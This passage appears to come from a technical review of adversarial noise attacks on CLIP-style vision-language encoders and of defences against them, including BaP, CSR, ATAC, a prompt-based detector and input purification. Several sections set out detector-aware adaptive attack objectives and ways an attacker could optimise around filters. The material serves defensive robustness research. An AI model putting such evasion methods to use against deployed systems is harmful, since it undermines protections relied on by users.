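They first compare 1,000 ImageNet images with attacked versions and average the differences in one layer of the encoder. They then keep the parts of this difference that lie in directions clean images hardly use. This gives a trigger direction $d$. They also choose a response direction $r$ from a text such as "a white teapot", again restricted to directions that clean images hardly use, and change the layer's weights $W$ to

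$$W'=W+\frac{r\,d^\top}{\|d\|^2}$$

An input equal to $d$ now produces the old output plus $r$, while an input at a right angle to $d$ produces the same output as before. The choice of text barely affects the results, since the text only labels a direction that the program can read.

At test time, the program measures how strongly the layer responds along $r$. If the response reaches a threshold of 1.93, the program corrects the image in three steps within 4/255. Two steps move the vector away from its current position, and one moves the layer's activity back towards the range typical of clean images. The team set the threshold so that 95% of the clean calibration images score below it. Some clean images therefore get an unnecessary correction, and accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures fell from 63.9% to 60.3%.

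Changing the weights took under 3 milliseconds. Clean images then took 3.8 milliseconds each, and attacked images took 57.4 milliseconds each. Across the 16 collections, accuracy was 61.1% on clean images and 52.3% on images with noise of 1/255.

### Tests against different objectives

Both teams also tested several kinds of noise, including noise made with the plain cross-modal objective, which lowers the cosine similarity between an image and its paired text. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet with noise of 4/255 and 50 steps. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for projected gradient descent and the second is for AutoAttack. The counterattack is the defence from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*.

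| Attack | Undefended | Counterattack | CSR | BaP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 40.9 | 62.5 | 60.3 |
| Away from the paired text | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.7 / 0.3 | 60.3 / 60.1 | 34.6 / 35.1 |
| Away from the clean image | 0.1 / 0.0 | 10.2 / 1.6 | 49.7 / 47.6 | 42.4 / 40.0 |
| Towards a chosen wrong class | 0.0 / 0.0 | 25.4 / 6.2 | 46.9 / 45.0 | 36.1 / 36.9 |

After an attack on the match between image and text, CSR restores almost all of the clean accuracy, BaP restores a little over half of it, and the counterattack hardly helps. Accuracy with CSR is about 10 points higher after the text-based attack than after the image-only one, but with BaP it is lower, so neither objective is stronger against every defence.

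The attacker's access to the defence differed slightly between the two tests. Wang and colleagues computed their noise on the edited encoder, so their attacker had the changed weights but ignored the detector and the correction. Nie and colleagues did not change the encoder, and their attack objectives included neither the filter nor the correction.

BaP's protection weakens at the higher noise level. With AutoAttack at 4/255, it reached 35.3% on general object collections but only 8.2% on scenes. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports a similar sharp decline for existing test-time defences as attacks get stronger. Its own method adjusts the strength of the correction for each image by comparing how far the image vector moves under weak and strong random noise.

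CSR again did better than BaP in captioning. In Nie and colleagues' test on LLaVA, with attack noise limited to 16/255, CSR raised the share of correct captions from 21.3% to 64.3%; the share on clean images was 99.2%. BaP raised LLaVA's caption score from 21.1 to 24.6 at the same noise limit. The attacks and scoring differed, but CSR also raised caption accuracy on Qwen2.5-VL from 18.0% to 57.0% under the attack used to test BaP.

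Of the two teams, only Nie and colleagues report a patch test. They put a 32-by-32-pixel square, about 2% of the picture, in one corner and optimised it to make the model predict a chosen wrong class. Accuracy was 57.3% with CSR and 0.0% without it. They don't describe the patch as universal, so the result doesn't show how well CSR would work against AdvCLIP or the boundary patch. An attack that changed only the colours of the whole picture reduced accuracy with CSR to 3.7%, because a filter that removes detail doesn't remove a colour shift.

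### When an attack improves accuracy

Some of CSR's results are inconsistent with a worst-case test. On general object collections, accuracy under projected gradient descent rises from 69.8% to 78.0% as the perturbation limit increases from 1/255 to 4/255. On scenes, corrected images at 4/255 are classified more accurately (43.8%) than clean ones (39.8%). Nie and colleagues suggest that attacked images contain information about the direction of the decision boundary, and that CSR uses it.

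A defence that overcorrects an attack can make CLIP classify correctly a photo that it would have got wrong without the attack. In a made-up example, the right text initially scores 0.01 below the best wrong text. An attacker who knows the right label pushes the image away from that text, widening the gap to 0.21. The defence reverses this change of 0.20 but goes 10% too far. It moves the right text up by 0.22 relative to the wrong one, which puts the right text 0.01 ahead.

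ATAC, by Su and Balogh, shows this effect much more strongly. It makes five copies of an image by flipping it and rotating it by 15° and 30° in both directions. If the copies' vectors all differ from the original's in much the same direction, it treats the image as attacked and adds seven times the average difference to the image vector. (The published formula has the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, since that would move the vector away from the copies.) If the copies undo a fifth of the attack, this correction moves the vector back by 140% of the distance the attack had moved it.

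On CIFAR-100, ATAC's accuracy was 52.7% on clean images and 86.3% on attacked ones. Averaged over 13 datasets, it was 60.2% on clean images, about 2 points below undefended CLIP, and 80.9% on attacked ones. Processing time remains modest, at 18.4 milliseconds per image compared with 3.6 without ATAC. Su and Balogh themselves say that ATAC exploits a flaw in untargeted gradient attacks, which reveal the correct label by moving each image away from it.

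This may also be why CSR does better after the text-based attack than after the image-only attack, which doesn't use the label. BaP does better after the image-only attack, perhaps because its correction starts with an unguided move away from the attacked vector and so doesn't retrace the attacker's path.

High accuracy of this kind applies to the attacks tested and could be useful against an attacker who copies a standard method. It does not guarantee any minimum accuracy against an attacker who has studied the defence.

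### Attacks that take the defence into account

Wang and colleagues tested BaP against an attacker who knows about its detector. With $p(x)$ for the probe's response, the attacker raises

$$\text{classification loss}-\beta\,\max\big(0,\;p(x)-1.93\big)$$

so that an image loses value for the attacker if the detector would flag it. The weight $\beta$ sets how much this counts. The team used ten steps at 1/255 on ImageNet:

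| Weight $\beta$ | Accuracy without BaP | Accuracy with BaP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 39.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 27.2% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 34.7% |

BaP loses nearly a third of its protection when the attacker knows the detector. Putting the highest weight on avoiding detection makes the attack less damaging.

The attack still had clear weaknesses. If an altered image fools the encoder and escapes the detector, BaP doesn't correct it and the answer stays wrong. At a weight of 0.1, only 0.3% of the images were classified correctly without BaP, so nearly all of the 27.2% classified correctly with it must have triggered the detector and been corrected successfully. More steps, or a separate weight for each image, might let more of them escape detection. The attack also ignored the correction, whereas a stronger one would compute it at each step and judge the image by CLIP's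 output after correction.

Su and Balogh also ran adaptive attacks on ATAC. They describe its remaining robustness as "nontrivial" and better than that of other test-time defences. They report that it still outperformed those defences against attacks that limit or eliminate the flaw ATAC exploits.

Nie and colleagues report no adaptive attack on CSR. Such an attack would have to move the image away from its text while keeping the filtered and unfiltered versions similar, or use noise that still works after the correction. Their analysis suggests that avoiding the filter would weaken the attack, because CLIP is most sensitive to fine detail. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that the attack's direction conflicts with the direction that keeps the two versions similar. This conflict makes an adaptive attack harder but doesn't rule it out, and without a test we can't tell how much of CSR's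 60% would remain.

Adaptive tests also matter for retrained encoders. When Hu and colleagues recomputed their infrared pattern against the retrained model, it regained most of its effect.

### Detecting noise with text prompts

A detector leaves the image alone and only decides whether to trust it. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, use CLIP's own texts for this:

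1. They write ten descriptions of disturbed pictures, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", and compute their text vectors.
2. They measure the cosines between these texts and 200 clean images, and put the ten sets of cosines on a common scale.
3. They find the combination of the ten cosines that varies most among the clean images (the first principal component).
4. They score each new image with this combination. A higher score means that the image is more likely to be altered.

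The method needs no training and takes 9.1 milliseconds per image. The team measures success with AUROC, the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. In these tests on Tiny-ImageNet, the attacks targeted four ordinary classifiers:

| Attacked classifier | PGD | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Average of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
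| Wide-ResNet | 99.7 | 99.8 | 78.0 | 77.6 | 92.5 |
| ResNet34 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 86.3 | 85.6 | 93.3 |
| DeiT-Small | 98.2 | 98.4 | 77.3 | 78.6 | 92.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 95.4 | 97.9 | 62.8 | 63.5 | 85.0 |

PGD and AutoAttack used noise of up to 8/255, which looks random and is fairly easy to notice. Even a simple noise estimate that didn't use CLIP reached 97.4% for PGD on Wide-ResNet. The detector is much less reliable against the Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks, whose changes follow the edges in the picture.

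The detector is sensitive to the wording of its texts. "An image with noise" worked, but "A noisy image", which means almost the same, didn't work at all. Krakover and colleagues chose the texts by hand according to how well they separated clean from attacked images. They therefore used some attacked images to design the detector, although it needs none once it is running.

The detector doesn't change the accuracy on images it accepts, but it wrongly rejects some clean images. The number it rejects depends on the threshold, so an AUROC doesn't give it. If a threshold flags 5% of clean images and one image in a thousand is altered, there would be about 50 false alarms among 1,000 images for a single real attack.

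For attacks on a shared embedding space, the more serious gap is that Krakover and colleagues computed none of their noise on CLIP. They attacked another classifier and used CLIP only for detection. If CLIP is the target, the attacker already controls the vector that the detector uses and could add the ten cosines to the attack's objective. The team tested neither this kind of attack nor a universal patch. The detection step in CSR was tested on attacks that did target CLIP. It reached an AUROC above 95% on all 15 datasets tested, but again the attacker didn't know about the detector.

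### Cleaning every image

The simplest defence is to smooth every image. In Nie and colleagues' tests, low-pass filtering alone raised average accuracy from 1.0% to 34.5% on images with noise of 1/255, but lowered it from 63.6% to 56.7% on clean images.

Fang and colleagues tested input cleaning against C-PGC noise computed on ALBEF. Average smoothing, which replaces each colour value with the mean of its neighbourhood, reduced text-retrieval failures on ALBEF from 90.13% to 29.09%. One reason is that neighbouring changes can cancel. If the noise alternates between +12 and −12 like a chessboard, a square of 3 by 3 pixels contains five changes of one sign and four of the other, so their average is about 1.3 in size.

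These figures may underestimate how much of the image attack smoothing removed. C-PGC also replaces a word in the text, which no image filter can undo. That word could account for a large part of the 29.09%, since replacing one word made between 9% and 23% of ALBEF's text retrievals fail in other studies. The blurring itself may have caused some of the remaining failures.

Diffusion purification adds random noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to remove it, ideally along with the attack. On X-VLM, by contrast, it raised text-retrieval failures from 20.53% to 66.06%. Since most of the attacks on X-VLM had failed before purification, the purifier itself must have caused many of these failures. It may have changed small details needed to tell which caption belongs to which photograph.

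How much the attack contributed depends on the clean baseline. Fang and colleagues count failures among pairs that the model originally matched correctly. If "originally" means before purification, their rate includes every match that the purifier destroys. If purification alone made 60% of the clean queries fail, for example, the attack would account for only about 6 points of the 66.06% failure rate. A fair baseline would include only the pairs that the model still matches correctly after the clean images are purified. Without such a baseline, the 66.06% can't be used to measure C-PGC's strength.

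The smoothing result has the opposite weakness, because it compares the same attack before and after cleaning, and the attacker apparently didn't prepare for the filter. C-PGC's training includes resized and noisy copies of each image, which may help its noise survive mild changes, but this isn't the same as training with the filter in place. Averaging neighbouring pixels has a usable gradient, so an attacker could include the filter when optimising the noise and look for broader patterns that don't cancel. For example, if all nine changes in a square are +12, their average is still +12.
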